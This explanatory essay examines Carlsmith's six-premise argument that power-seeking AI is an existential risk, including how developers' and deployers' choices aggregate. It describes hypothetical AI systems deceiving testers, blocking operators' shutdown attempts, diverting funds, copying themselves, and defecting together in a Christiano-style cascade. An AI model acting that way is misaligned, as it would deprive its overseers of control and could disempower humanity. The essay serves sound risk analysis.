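# How the 2021 Open Philanthropy report on power-seeking AI adds up the choices of many developers and deployers

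## The report and its six-premise argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made public in April 2021, examines one way artificial intelligence could ruin the human future. People build AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals, the goals turn out to differ from what the builders intended, and the systems take power from humans and keep it. Carlsmith breaks the case for expecting this into six premises, assigns each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities. He estimated about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Laboratories, companies, governments and customers would probably all contribute to it through their choices, and the size of the risk depends partly on how those choices add up.

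### Origin and purpose

Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk among other causes, as part of its Worldview Investigations programme. Open Philanthropy announced the programme in its plans for 2019 as a way to examine, document and invite debate on the disputable views behind its choice of causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls an early meeting about the team's purpose. The hope was that a thoughtful reader who did not trust the staff could still follow the organisation's thinking about AI, and either come to agree or point to the mistake. Six separate premises suit that purpose, since a reader who rejects one number can replace it and keep the rest.

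The estimates are Carlsmith's own. According to Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, the organisation has no institutional view on AI, and its staff often disagree. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Carlsmith now works at the AI company Anthropic, where he helped write the constitution for its model Claude, as he said at Yale in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026).

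### Four terms

The premises are hard to read without the vocabulary, which Carlsmith defines with some care.

An *APS system* is an AI system with three properties. It has advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking or persuasion. It plans, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. And it has strategic awareness, meaning that its model can represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people and things. The closest everyday comparison is an outstanding finance director, who plans and understands what control of the company's bank account would make possible. A thermostat is not an APS system because it does not plan. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, does plan, but its model covers only the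 game. Several simpler programs can together form an APS system. Carlsmith imagines an automated chief executive in which one program proposes plans, another predicts earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the work.

The PS in *practical PS-alignment* stands for power-seeking. In Carlsmith's sense, behaviour is misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it results from the system's objectives rather than a lack of skill. Much misaligned behaviour does not involve seeking power. A program that runs an electrical grid and wrongly sends all the current to one of two towns does harm, but it does not resist when engineers switch it off. A system is practically PS-aligned if it never seeks power in unintended ways on any input it will in fact receive. Full PS-alignment requires this for every input that the laws of physics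 allow. Practical PS-alignment therefore depends on what other people do as well as on the system. A shop assistant who would empty the till if left alone at night, but never is, counts as practically aligned. If a new owner changes the opening hours so that the assistant is left alone at night, the same assistant becomes practically misaligned without having changed.

Carlsmith limits his topic to whether an AI system behaves as its designer or designers intend, and he grants that they may intend bad things. Other researchers hold that the harder and more important problem is getting many people and many AI systems to interact successfully. Carlsmith disagrees about the priority, and says he would feel substantially better about the situation if we could already make systems behave as their designers intend.

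*Deployment* is the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains influence on the real world, even if only through humans following its advice. Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity, though he accepts that it often happens by degrees. He also allows for unintentional deployment, in which a system breaks out of its test environment. The developer builds the system and the deployer puts it to use, though one organisation may do both.

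*Correction* means noticing that a system is seeking power in unintended ways and stopping it from gaining or keeping that power. Some corrections would be easy, as when a laboratory sees that its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Others would be very difficult, for example if a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

### The premises and their product

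Each probability Carlsmith gives after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. In each row, the right-hand column shows the product of the probabilities so far, which is the chance that all the premises up to that row are true.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
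| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Developing APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed is much harder than developing ones that would be practically PS-misaligned, yet are at least superficially attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
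| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Written out, the sum is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

The first figure rests mainly on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by other Open Philanthropy studies and by expert opinion, and he encourages readers with different forecasts to use their own. The second premise uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material for them, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer a fireproof one. So the premise can hold even if nobody particularly wants a strategically aware planner, as long as one is the cheapest way to get the work done. The remaining 20%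 comes mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised programs, which do not constitute an APS system, could do the same work.

Premise 3 has one of the two lowest probabilities, and Carlsmith seems least sure what to think about it. He expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but the premise compares the practical difficulty of making a system that will behave well in the circumstances it meets with that of making one that won't but looks good enough to use. The second kind of system can look good because it deceives people, or because it is useful and its users mistakenly believe they can control it.

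Premise 4, the high-impact failures premise, requires a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives it 65% because he has already assumed that dangerous systems are easier to make than safe ones and tempting to use. He counts against it the warning shots he expects beforehand (misbehaviour in weaker systems, caught early enough to reveal a wider problem), possible limits on what the systems can do, and everyone's strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake. Premise 5, the disempowerment premise, is lower at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is still far short of humanity's permanent loss of control. The last premise is close to a matter of definition. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation, and he thinks an involuntary and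 permanent loss of power very likely qualifies.

Carlsmith asks readers to treat these estimates as tentative. The product ranges from about 0.1% to about 40% when he uses low-end and high-end values for the premises. He would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for catastrophes that bypass a premise, such as one that begins with an unintentional deployment. He also worries that the method biases the result, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower estimate. As a partial check, he compresses the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%.

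In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. To reach 10%, the total had to nearly double. Only premises 3 and 5, both at 40%, were low enough for one of them to account for that alone, by rising to about 78%. Otherwise several premises must have changed together. In 2025 Carlsmith wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built at companies like Anthropic destroys the entire future of the human species. That claim is broader and has no 2070 deadline, so it should not be read as an update of the earlier estimate.

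### Some actor, every actor, all actors as one

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid for any chain of statements, even if the statements are about different people. A reader therefore cannot tell from the arithmetic when the subject has changed.

Suppose five people share a house with a garden gate and a dog. The dog gets out if someone leaves the gate open and the household does not notice in time. A cautious owner might put 23% on the first event and 50% on the second given the first, and conclude that the dog has about an 11% chance of escaping. The first event requires a lapse by only one of the five people. The second depends on the group, and it is unclear whether "noticing" means a glance from the kitchen window or also requires someone to go out and shut the gate. It is also unclear whether each person will assume that another has already looked. The phrase "given the first"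 means only that the gate is assumed to be open, without specifying who has to act.

The first figure also doesn't show how many people are involved. If each of the five forgets the gate on 5% of days, independently of the others, then at least one of them forgets on about 23% of days. The chance that all five forget on the same day is about one in three million. An owner who thinks of "the household" as one moderately careful person would say 5%. All three answers start from the same facts. Conversely, 23% on its own could describe five people who each forget on 5% of days, or a single tenant who forgets on almost one day in four. The single tenant needs to be spoken to, while the house of five probably needs a gate that closes itself.

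Carlsmith worries that, in arguments with many steps, people find it hard to imagine fully what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true. The open gate raises a related problem because it is also evidence about the household. Perhaps everybody is distracted this week, which makes it less likely than usual that somebody will notice. To estimate the second probability well, one has to know whose carelessness left the gate open and whether the same people are now supposed to be keeping watch.

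Statements about AI developers can be read in the same three ways. On the *some actor* reading, "developers will deploy a dangerous system" is true if at least one developer does so, even if the rest are careful. On the *every actor* reading, it is true only if they all do. On the *all actors as one* reading, "developers" means a single decision-maker with one set of beliefs and one choice to make, as when people say that France has decided something.

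The first two readings switch when the sentence is negated. If it is false that some developer will deploy a dangerous system, then every developer will refrain. So if one careless actor is enough to create the danger, safety depends on every actor, and it matters whether an estimator had the danger or the safety condition in mind. Treating all actors as one is accurate when the group has a real means of deciding together, such as a treaty, a regulator or a house rule about the gate. In other cases it is only shorthand, and it leaves unexplained how many separate choices turn into one outcome.

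Carlsmith writes in more than one of these ways. His chapter on deployment has a passage on the number of "relevant actors", a phrase he does not define but uses for the laboratories, companies, governments and others whose choices matter. When he explains his 40% estimate for the disempowerment premise, he considers the possibility that "the world gets its act together".

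## What each premise says about who acts and what is added up

Carlsmith gives his probabilities for the six premises in chapter 8. The only people who make choices in the premises as worded there are the "relevant decision-makers" of premise 3, described in brackets as people who may not know that their system is dangerous. Humanity appears in premise 5 as the party that loses power. The rest of the wording concerns AI systems, incentives and degrees of difficulty, so readers have to work out from the surrounding chapters whose choices would make each premise true.

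| Premise | Who acts | What counts | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | Nobody in the premise; "humans" in chapter 2 | Whether anyone could build an APS system and pay for it | Some actor |
| 2. Incentives | Nobody in the premise; "relevant actors" in chapter 3 | How strong the incentives are | Some actor, though Carlsmith has many in mind |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | "Relevant decision-makers", who may be unaware of the danger | How much harder safe systems are to make than tempting unsafe ones | All actors as one for the difficulty; some actor for the temptation |
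| 4. High-impact failures | Deployed AI systems; no deployer | Dollars of damage, added up over systems | Some systems, taken together |
| 5. Disempowerment | AI systems that seek power; nobody who might stop them | Power that humans lose, added up over systems | Some systems, taken together, against nearly every human |
| 6. Catastrophe | Nobody | Value lost from the future | Humanity as one |

### Who could build an APS system, and who would want to

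Premise 1 is true if at least one builder could make and afford an APS system by 2070. It would hold if a single government could do so in 2069, with nobody else close, or if five hundred companies could each do so in 2040. Carlsmith's 65% covers both cases, although their consequences would differ greatly. He expects that once some actors can build such systems, the number who can will grow unless somebody works to prevent it. The earlier the first actors can build them, the more builders there will therefore tend to be by 2070, and the probabilities for the later premises have to average over all these cases.

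Carlsmith does not specify in premise 2 who has the incentives. Taken literally, the premise would hold if one army badly wanted a strategic planner and no company did. Chapter 3 opens with a broader question, whether "relevant actors" will have strong incentives, "especially on a widespread scale". The difference may not matter much here, because Carlsmith's main argument is that planning and strategic awareness are useful for running companies, managing experiments and pursuing political or military goals, and many organisations do at least one of these things.

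The counter-incentives vary more between actors. People might avoid building APS systems because of the danger, or because such systems might have interests that deserve moral concern. Carlsmith adds that actors will weigh each of these concerns differently. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith quotes a later conclusion that does identify who has the incentives, which he expects to be strong "among many actors, of widely varying levels of social responsibility".

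### One difficulty for every developer

For premise 3, Carlsmith gives a 40% probability that safe systems will be much harder to make than unsafe ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy". This single estimate covers all developers in the world.

There is some case for a single figure, since developers who use similar methods will run into similar problems. Carlsmith lists the ease of ensuring practical PS-alignment as one thing that could make different actors' systems turn out safe or unsafe together. But the same difficulty can lead to different results. Suppose a fireproof warehouse costs every builder in town four times as much as an ordinary one. Some pay for the fireproof warehouse, some decide to do without one, and some build the ordinary one and hope it doesn't burn. Premise 3 is likewise a claim about relative difficulty, and it leaves open how many developers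 take the easier option.

The difficulty also depends partly on deployers. Designers have to make a system that behaves well on some set of inputs, and then "they (and other decision-makers)" have to make sure it receives only those inputs. A system harmless on a hospital's isolated computer might seek power at a trading firm that gives it internet access and a brokerage account, and its developer may know little about that firm.

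Carlsmith also doesn't specify in premise 3 who would have to find the unsafe system attractive. He comes closest when he explains premise 4, where he writes that such systems would be tempting "to some at least". Premise 3 is more probable if the system only has to attract some actors. A developer could fairly easily build an unsafe system that attracts one reckless company out of fifty, though it would still take some work, since Carlsmith expects even very incautious actors to test a system extensively. If the system also had to attract the other forty-nine companies, it would have to pass their tests and satisfy their lawyers. That would make it harder to build, which would narrow the gap in difficulty between safe and unsafe systems.

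His reasons for the 40% draw on both readings. His reasons against the premise are regulation, liability, public backlash and the threat of personal harm, all of which would discourage a typical decision-maker. His reasons for it are unhealthy competition and differences in caution, which matter most for the least careful decision-makers.

### The missing deployment premise

None of the six premises states plainly that somebody will deploy a practically PS-misaligned APS system. Premise 3 could be true even if nobody does, because everyone might see that safe systems are much harder to make than unsafe but tempting ones, and leave the tempting ones in the laboratory. Carlsmith makes this point with aeroplanes. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, rather than to keep crashing. Premise 4 begins with the words "Some deployed APS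 systems", so it assumes the decision to deploy has already been made. The step from Premise 3 to Premise 4 is contained partly in the phrase "attractive to deploy" in the first and partly in the word "deployed" in the second.

The omission is a little surprising, because the chapters otherwise match the premises one for one. Chapters 2, 3 and 4 cover timelines, incentives and alignment, and chapters 6 and 7 cover correction and catastrophe. Chapter 5, which comes where premise 4 would, is titled "Deployment", but Carlsmith gives that step no probability of its own.

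The argument is still valid without a separate premise, since premise 4 cannot be true unless somebody has deployed something. The cost is that the 65% has to cover two uncertain events. People must deploy practically PS-misaligned systems, and the damage must then pass $1 trillion. (That the systems meet inputs on which they seek power needs no further probability, because a practically PS-misaligned system is by definition one that will.) Let *p* be the probability that people deploy such systems, given the first three premises, and *q* the probability that the damage passes the threshold if they do. Then:

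*p* × *q* = 0.65

This holds if *p* is 95% and *q* about 68%, or if *p* is 70% and *q* about 93%. In the first case, somebody almost certainly deploys, and most of the remaining hope lies in limiting the damage. In the second, there is a 30% chance that nobody deploys, but very little hope if somebody does. A funder choosing between work to prevent deployment and work to contain failures would want to know which pair is closer to the truth. Carlsmith's reasons for the remaining 35% don't settle this, because limits on what the systems can do would reduce only the damage, while a good response to warning shots could prevent either the damage or the deployment.

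Carlsmith stated the missing step in a lecture for Harvard Effective Altruism in March 2022. His fourth claim in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* is that "we will, in fact, deploy misaligned systems" and that these will fail in serious ways. Later in the lecture he attaches the 65% to "actual deployed systems failing in high impact ways", which supports the view that the figure covers both deployment and failure.

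The "we" in that sentence is loose. On the reasons for deployment, Carlsmith says that having many actors makes coordination harder, and that even if many people are responsible, "it's easier to get one person who messes up". So "we will deploy" is true if one of us does. He also says he has become more worried since writing the report, especially about premises 2 to 5. Deployment is spread over premises 3 and 4, so anyone who became more pessimistic about deployment alone would have to raise at least two of the premises' probabilities.

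### Adding up damage

Carlsmith asks in premise 4 for power-seeking with a high impact, and gives as his example that the systems "collectively" cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. If *x*₁ is the damage that the first system does through misaligned power-seeking, *x*₂ the damage from the second, and so on up to the last of *n* systems, the condition is:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ > $1 trillion

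Suppose there are 200 incidents before 2070. In one, a purchasing system sets up a shell company and diverts money into it. In another, a cargo-scheduling system blocks its operators' attempts to switch it off, and several ports close for weeks. Each incident causes $5 billion in damage. That is a quarter of the roughly $20 billion in direct costs that Carlsmith cites for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and about a thirtieth of the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Nobody would call any one of these incidents a global catastrophe, but together they cause $1 trillion in damage. Any further damage would meet the condition, which requires a total above $1 trillion.

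A single disaster could also reach the $1 trillion threshold, but it would have to be very large. By the estimates Carlsmith cites for comparison, Chernobyl cost about $770 billion, which would fall short, and Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion.

The premise adds up damage across systems, regardless of who developed them. Two hundred laboratories might each be responsible for one incident, or two hundred companies might all be using the same model from one laboratory. The premise is equally true in both cases, although an inspector would have to visit two hundred laboratories in the first and only one in the second. Carlsmith allows an APS system to consist of many smaller ones, and a system may run as thousands of copies, so it may be unclear how many systems there are, but the total damage in dollars is the same however they are counted.

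The total includes losses caused by power-seeking, but not those caused by incompetence alone. A $5 billion loss would count if a trading system took the money to buy itself unauthorised computing power, but not if the system lost it by misjudging the price of a share.

The threshold also means that premise 4 can be false even if some deployed systems misbehave. The world could go through 150 of the $5 billion incidents, or $750 billion of damage, and the premise would still be false. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the premises as reasons for hope and gives a 35% probability that APS systems "won't" seek power in such high-impact ways. This version still uses the collective total, so the hopeful outcome allows for many careless developers, as long as their combined damage stays below the threshold.

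### Adding up power

Premise 5 also involves a sum, since some of the misaligned power-seeking has to scale "in aggregate" until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. This sum is harder to calculate because power has no unit comparable to the dollar. Carlsmith describes power loosely as the sort of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. Much of it is also relative. When one AI system takes a data centre from another, the two systems together have no more power than before, and humans are no worse off. The sum therefore has to count the power that humans have lost and won't get back.

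As an artificial example, suppose control over the world's money, factories, computers and weapons could be divided into percentages. Humans would be left with 2% whether one system controlled 98% or 49 systems controlled 2% each. This would be true even if the 49 systems were bitter rivals, and even though none of them would control more than humans did.

The total damage in premise 4 is a poor measure of the loss of human power in premise 5. Two hundred thefts of $5 billion each would add up to $1 trillion but leave governments, courts and armies as they were. Carlsmith also notes that an AI system could gain power largely by peaceful means, for instance by selling valuable goods and services. Humans could then lose control without anything that looked like a trillion dollars of damage. Read strictly, such a case might meet premise 5 but not premise 4, though the word "say" before the trillion-dollar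 figure suggests that it isn't an exact threshold.

Discussions of AI risk often assume what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *unipolar* scenario, in which one agent comes to dominate the world. In section 6.3, Carlsmith argues that the danger also includes *multipolar* scenarios, in which many systems of similar ability compete in some matters and cooperate in others. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which have very little say in the world even though no single person or institution rules it. The comparison supports the point that rivalry among the strong need not help the weak, since wars between humans have not given chimpanzees back their forests. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will reach such a position, because chimpanzees, unlike AI developers, never had the chance to inspect, test and switch off what came to dominate them.

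Carlsmith also says he would regard the human position as tenuous if "basically all" of the most capable APS systems were seeking power in misaligned ways, and these systems drove and controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. "Basically all" is much closer to "every" than to "some", though Carlsmith does not say that anything less would be safe. He suggests that so many systems could fail at once for a common reason, which is that nobody has found a method of alignment that keeps up with growing capabilities at a competitive cost. The word "some" in premise 5 covers two cases that differ greatly in how many developers have to fail. If one system is far ahead of the rest, a failure by one developer might be enough for disempowerment. If many systems are about equally capable, it probably takes failures by most of the leading developers, because the systems that still work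 for humans can counter the others.

In his chapter on deployment, Carlsmith writes that misbehaviour by many uncoordinated systems can add up to catastrophe even if no single system or deployment causes it, and he cites a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the second half of his essay *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano imagines that training produces systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as doing so earns them influence, and people come to rely on them throughout the economy. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack causes a few of them to fail. These failures spread the disruption, and other systems find that cooperation no longer serves them and stop cooperating too, without needing a common plan.

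In a scenario like this, the total is more than a plain sum because one failure can cause the next. Suppose there are 100 systems. The first misbehaves whatever the others do, the second misbehaves once one other system has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the hundredth. The first failure then sets off all the rest. If only the second system is changed, so that it also misbehaves only after two others have, the first system fails and no others follow. Both groups contain 100 systems that would misbehave under some conditions, so putting a number on premise 5 requires a view about how the systems would react to one another as well as how many of them are dangerous.

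### From the designers' intentions to humanity's

Premise 6 treats humanity as one party with one future, and it also changes whose intentions matter. In premises 3 to 5, power-seeking is misaligned if a system's designers did not intend it. When Carlsmith explains premise 6, he is concerned with a loss of power that humanity did not choose. He grants that sharing power with AI systems might be right, provided that "we" do so on purpose.

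A developer could build a system to take power from everybody else on the developer's behalf. If it succeeded, nearly everyone would lose power against their will, but the system would have done what its designers intended, so Carlsmith leaves such cases out of his estimate. A less obvious case is a developer who thinks that a system will probably seek power, would prefer that it didn't, and deploys it anyway. Carlsmith counts the power-seeking in this case as unintended and admits that the choice isn't especially principled. The choice matters a good deal because his argument relies heavily on actors who are willing to take this sort of risk.

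### How the wording changes between versions

A version of Carlsmith's report less than half as long as the original came out in 2025 as a chapter of the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes Carlsmith's list of premises from that chapter, changing it only by labelling each premise and dropping the condition that the earlier premises are true. Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, quoted the same list while the chapter was awaiting publication. The list's wording is almost identical to that of the 2021 abstract.

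| Version | Incentives to | Deployment of misaligned systems | Damage | Loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction, 2021 | Build and deploy | "Some deployed APS systems" | Collectively over $1 trillion | In aggregate, permanent |
| Chapter 8, 2021 | Build | "Some deployed APS systems" | Collectively over $1 trillion | In aggregate, permanent |
| Appendix, three premises | No such premise | "Deployed" systems are the subject of the last premise | No threshold | At a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe |
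| Appendix, six premises reversed | Build | "APS systems", without "deployed" | Collectively over $1 trillion | In aggregate, permanent |
| Abstract, 2021 | Build | "Some such misaligned systems" | "High-impact", with no total | "This problem will scale" |
| Talk, 2022 | Build | "We will, in fact, deploy" | $1 trillion or more, without "collectively" | The failures scale to full disempowerment |
| Chapter, 2025 | Build | "Some such misaligned systems" | "High-impact", with no total | "This problem will scale" |

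Dropping "and deploy" from premise 2 changes little. Carlsmith's case for strong incentives rests on the tasks that people want AI systems to do, and a system that is never deployed does few of them. Hardly anyone who accepts 80% for incentives to build would choose a very different number for incentives to build and deploy. The omission does remove one of the few mentions of deployment in the list of premises.

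In the three-premise version, Carlsmith drops the premise about incentives and lowers the probability of alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%. He explains that without strong incentives, it is harder for an unsafe system to be attractive enough to deploy. His figures imply that alignment difficulty has a probability of about 15% without strong incentives, given an 80% probability of strong incentives and a 40% probability of alignment difficulty when they exist: (0.35 − 0.80 × 0.40) ÷ 0.20 = 0.15. The temptation to deploy therefore depends heavily on premise 2, even where Carlsmith mentions only building.

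Read strictly, premise 4 becomes a different claim without "collectively". The 200 incidents of $5 billion satisfy the version in chapter 8, but in the abstract Carlsmith writes only that some misaligned systems "will seek power over humans in high-impact ways", and a reader could fairly object that none of the 200 systems did so. The abstract also leaves "deployed" out of this premise, so it would cover a system that does serious harm from inside a test environment. Nothing suggests that Carlsmith meant to change his position, and the numbers in chapter 8 are for the fuller wording.

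The abstract omits "in aggregate", but its wording still allows for many systems, because Carlsmith writes that "this problem" will scale, and a problem can involve any number of them. He also omits the phrase in his 2022 talk, but tells the audience that many misaligned systems could cause the catastrophe together, and uses the chimpanzee example again. The abstract's omission of "permanently" matters more if read literally, since humanity might recover from a complete but temporary loss of power, and premise 6 would then be far from certain.

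The missing phrase can still matter to a critic who works from the shorter wording. Thorstad examines *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals and that agents with many different goals will therefore seek it. He argues that Carlsmith's conclusion needs a strong form of this idea, in which a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue things like power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He doubts that many agents are like this, because most people want to be paid, but far fewer would rob a bank and hardly anyone wants to control the world.

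If many systems can disempower humanity in aggregate, however, none of them has to seek control of the whole world. Each of the forty-nine systems in the earlier example needs only its 2%. Thorstad's doubt still partly applies, because each system would have to take its share against its designers' intentions and keep it. He points out that an agent who values fairness or other people's welfare may refuse to do that even for a large gain. But each system needs much less ambition, and he himself says that people pursue modest amounts of power all the time.

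With the conditions removed, Carlsmith's probabilities no longer fit the premises. The probability of premise 4 is then the product of his first four probabilities, about 13.5%, or slightly more if other routes to the same damage are included.

Summaries by other people tend to blur who acts and how many systems fail. Rohin Shah's summary for the Alignment Newsletter (2021) begins with what "we" will likely build. *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2022 workshop poster, restates premise 4 as the claim that deployed AI systems "will fail in unintended and high-impact ways". This wording drops "some" and "collectively", so the premise sounds like a prediction about deployed systems in general.

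One could also paraphrase the whole argument as saying that some relevant actor deploys a dangerous system and humanity fails to correct it. This is not Carlsmith's wording, though he does write of "relevant actors" and "humanity's corrective efforts", and the conclusion of the shorter version comes close. There he finds it plausible that dangerous systems "will end up deployed anyway", without saying who deploys them, and that whatever efforts "we" make to contain and correct the problem will fail. The paraphrase is right that a single careless actor can start the trouble, but it is misleading about the scale, because one actor's system need not do a trillion dollars of damage, or disempower anybody, unless other people's systems add to it.

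## The deployment decision as one organisation's choice

In section 5.2, Carlsmith asks why anybody would deploy a practically PS-misaligned system. He imagines decision-makers at a laboratory, company or government who have an APS system and can deploy it, test it further, redesign or retrain it, or scrap the project. He stipulates that the system is practically PS-misaligned, but the decision-makers do not know this. They have only their own estimate of the danger, which may be very low.

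### Beliefs, benefits and costs

Carlsmith begins with that estimate and lists what affects its accuracy. It depends on how hard the decision-makers have looked for evidence, how good their testing tools are, and whether the system has deceived its testers. It also depends on how well they can predict and control conditions outside the laboratory, and how closely those conditions resemble the tests. Past experience of alignment problems helps, as does working in a field where people take such problems seriously. How well the decision-makers form beliefs in general also matters.

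They then consider benefits and costs in two cases, one in which the system is aligned and one in which it is not. Carlsmith's diagram of the decision has four boxes for this:

| | If the system is practically PS-aligned | If it is practically PS-misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Profit; power for themselves, their organisation, their country or its allies; solutions to social problems; prestige; the thrill and momentum of research; keeping up with a competitor; stopping someone else from deploying first | Some of the same benefits, especially in the short term, if they expect the failures to be small, rare or containable |
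| Costs | "Not discussed" | A product that fails because it is unsafe; legal, regulatory, reputational and economic costs; harm to themselves and the people they love; harm to society, as far as they care about it |

The decision-makers weight each column by how likely they think it is, add the two results, and compare the total with their other options. Carlsmith calls this a toy model and doesn't assume that anyone has to do the sum explicitly.

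The top right-hand box shows how people who suspect a problem might still deploy a system. For example, a company that expects trouble in three years may deploy anyway for the profits of the first two. The box marked "Not discussed" is a real gap, though understandable in a report about misalignment. An aligned system could still be expensive to run, put many people out of work, or serve a designer with bad intentions, and any of these would make deployment less attractive than the model implies.

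### The choice as a formula

Carlsmith gives the model in words and a diagram, but it is easy to write down. Let *m* be the probability that the decision-makers assign to misalignment, *B*₁ the benefit if the system is aligned, *B*₂ the benefit if it is misaligned, and *L* the loss if it is misaligned. The expected value of deployment is then:

*V* = (1 − *m*) × *B*₁ + *m* × (*B*₂ − *L*)

The organisation deploys if *V* is higher than the value of the best alternative. If the benefit *B* is the same in both cases, the formula simplifies to *V* = *B* − *m* × *L*.

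These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Carlsmith. Suppose that deployment brings a benefit of 100, that misalignment would cause the organisation a loss of 1,000, and that the decision-makers put the chance of misalignment at 5%. The expected value is 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so they deploy if the alternative is to do nothing, worth zero. If the loss to everybody, including the organisation, would be 10,000, counting all of it gives an expected value of 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −400, and by that measure they should not deploy.

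Nobody in this example has reasoned badly. The 5% may be a good estimate, meaning that one in twenty systems with such test results turns out to be misaligned. Carlsmith stipulates that this system is one of the misaligned ones, so the organisation ends up at −900 and society at −9,900.

The organisation deploys whenever *m* is below 10%, whereas counting everyone's losses would require *m* to be below 1%. When *m* is between 1% and 10%, the problem is that the organisation doesn't bear the full loss, and a more accurate estimate of *m* won't help unless it falls outside that range. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, where emitters do not pay the full social cost, but notes that a large enough AI failure could also harm the decision-makers themselves, perhaps immediately, which is seldom true of emissions. That possibility raises *L*, but perhaps not by much, since any one deployment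 may add little to the chance of such a failure.

In the example, 9,000 of the loss falls on other people. The organisation would not deploy if it counted more than a ninth of that as its own, because its loss would then exceed 2,000 and the expected value would be negative. Altruism could lead it to count the loss this way, as could a court that made it pay damages. Outsiders may also gain from deployment, for instance if the system designs a vaccine. At a 5% chance of misalignment, the total benefit would have to exceed 500 to justify the risk to everyone.

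Comparing immediate deployment with other options can also change the decision. Suppose a few months of retraining would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90 but also reduce *m* from 5% to 2%. Waiting would then be worth 90 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 70 to the organisation, so it would wait, even though deploying immediately was better than never deploying. Counting everyone's losses, the value of deploying after the delay is still −110. An organisation can therefore have a sound commercial reason to be more careful and still be much less careful than other people would like.

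### What "unified" covers

Each quantity in the formula belongs to a single decision-maker. Carlsmith expects the people involved to differ in their beliefs and in how they weigh costs and benefits, but writes that "for simplicity I'll treat the relevant decision-makers as unified".

The simplification treats the people inside one laboratory, company or government as a single decision-maker, but keeps different organisations separate. The table of benefits includes a competitor to keep up with and someone else who might deploy first, and neither would make sense if the decision-maker were the whole industry. Other organisations are part of the situation in which this one chooses, and Carlsmith discusses their number and variety immediately afterwards.

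Even inside one organisation, treating deployment as a single choice hides how much the outcome depends on the rules for making decisions. Suppose three directors accept the illustrative figures for benefit and private loss, but put the chance of misalignment at 2%, 4% and 30%. They value deployment at 80, 60 and −200 respectively. With these beliefs, they deploy if they decide by majority vote or if any director can launch without asking the others. They don't deploy if any director can veto a launch, or if they average their probabilities, which gives 12% and an expected value of −20. Someone who wanted to make this company safer might therefore do more by changing who can stop a launch than by improving the tests.

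### One set of designers, or many people and many systems

In section 4.1, where Carlsmith limits his topic to whether AI systems behave as their designers intend, a footnote restates the limit in terms from the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Delegation, in this vocabulary, is the handing over of tasks from people to AI systems, and the terms give the number of human stakeholders first and the number of AI systems second. Farmers who need water can illustrate all four kinds:

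| Delegation | Example |
|---|---|
| Single-single | One farmer has one system that waters the fields |
| Single-multi | One farmer has several systems that water, plant and sell |
| Multi-single | A village shares one system that divides up the water |
| Multi-multi | Every farmer has a system, and all the systems draw on the same river |

In these terms, Carlsmith writes about single-single and multi-single delegation, with one designer or one set of designers. Critch thinks the focus should be multi-multi delegation.

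In the river example, each system may do exactly what its farmer wants, and together they may still pump the river dry. Better alignment with individual farmers would not have saved the river, and might have emptied it sooner by making each system better at getting water. Critch has also argued that companies have commercial reasons to make AI systems that do what their customers want. If so, researchers who care about humanity's survival can add more by working on problems between customers, which no single company profits from solving.

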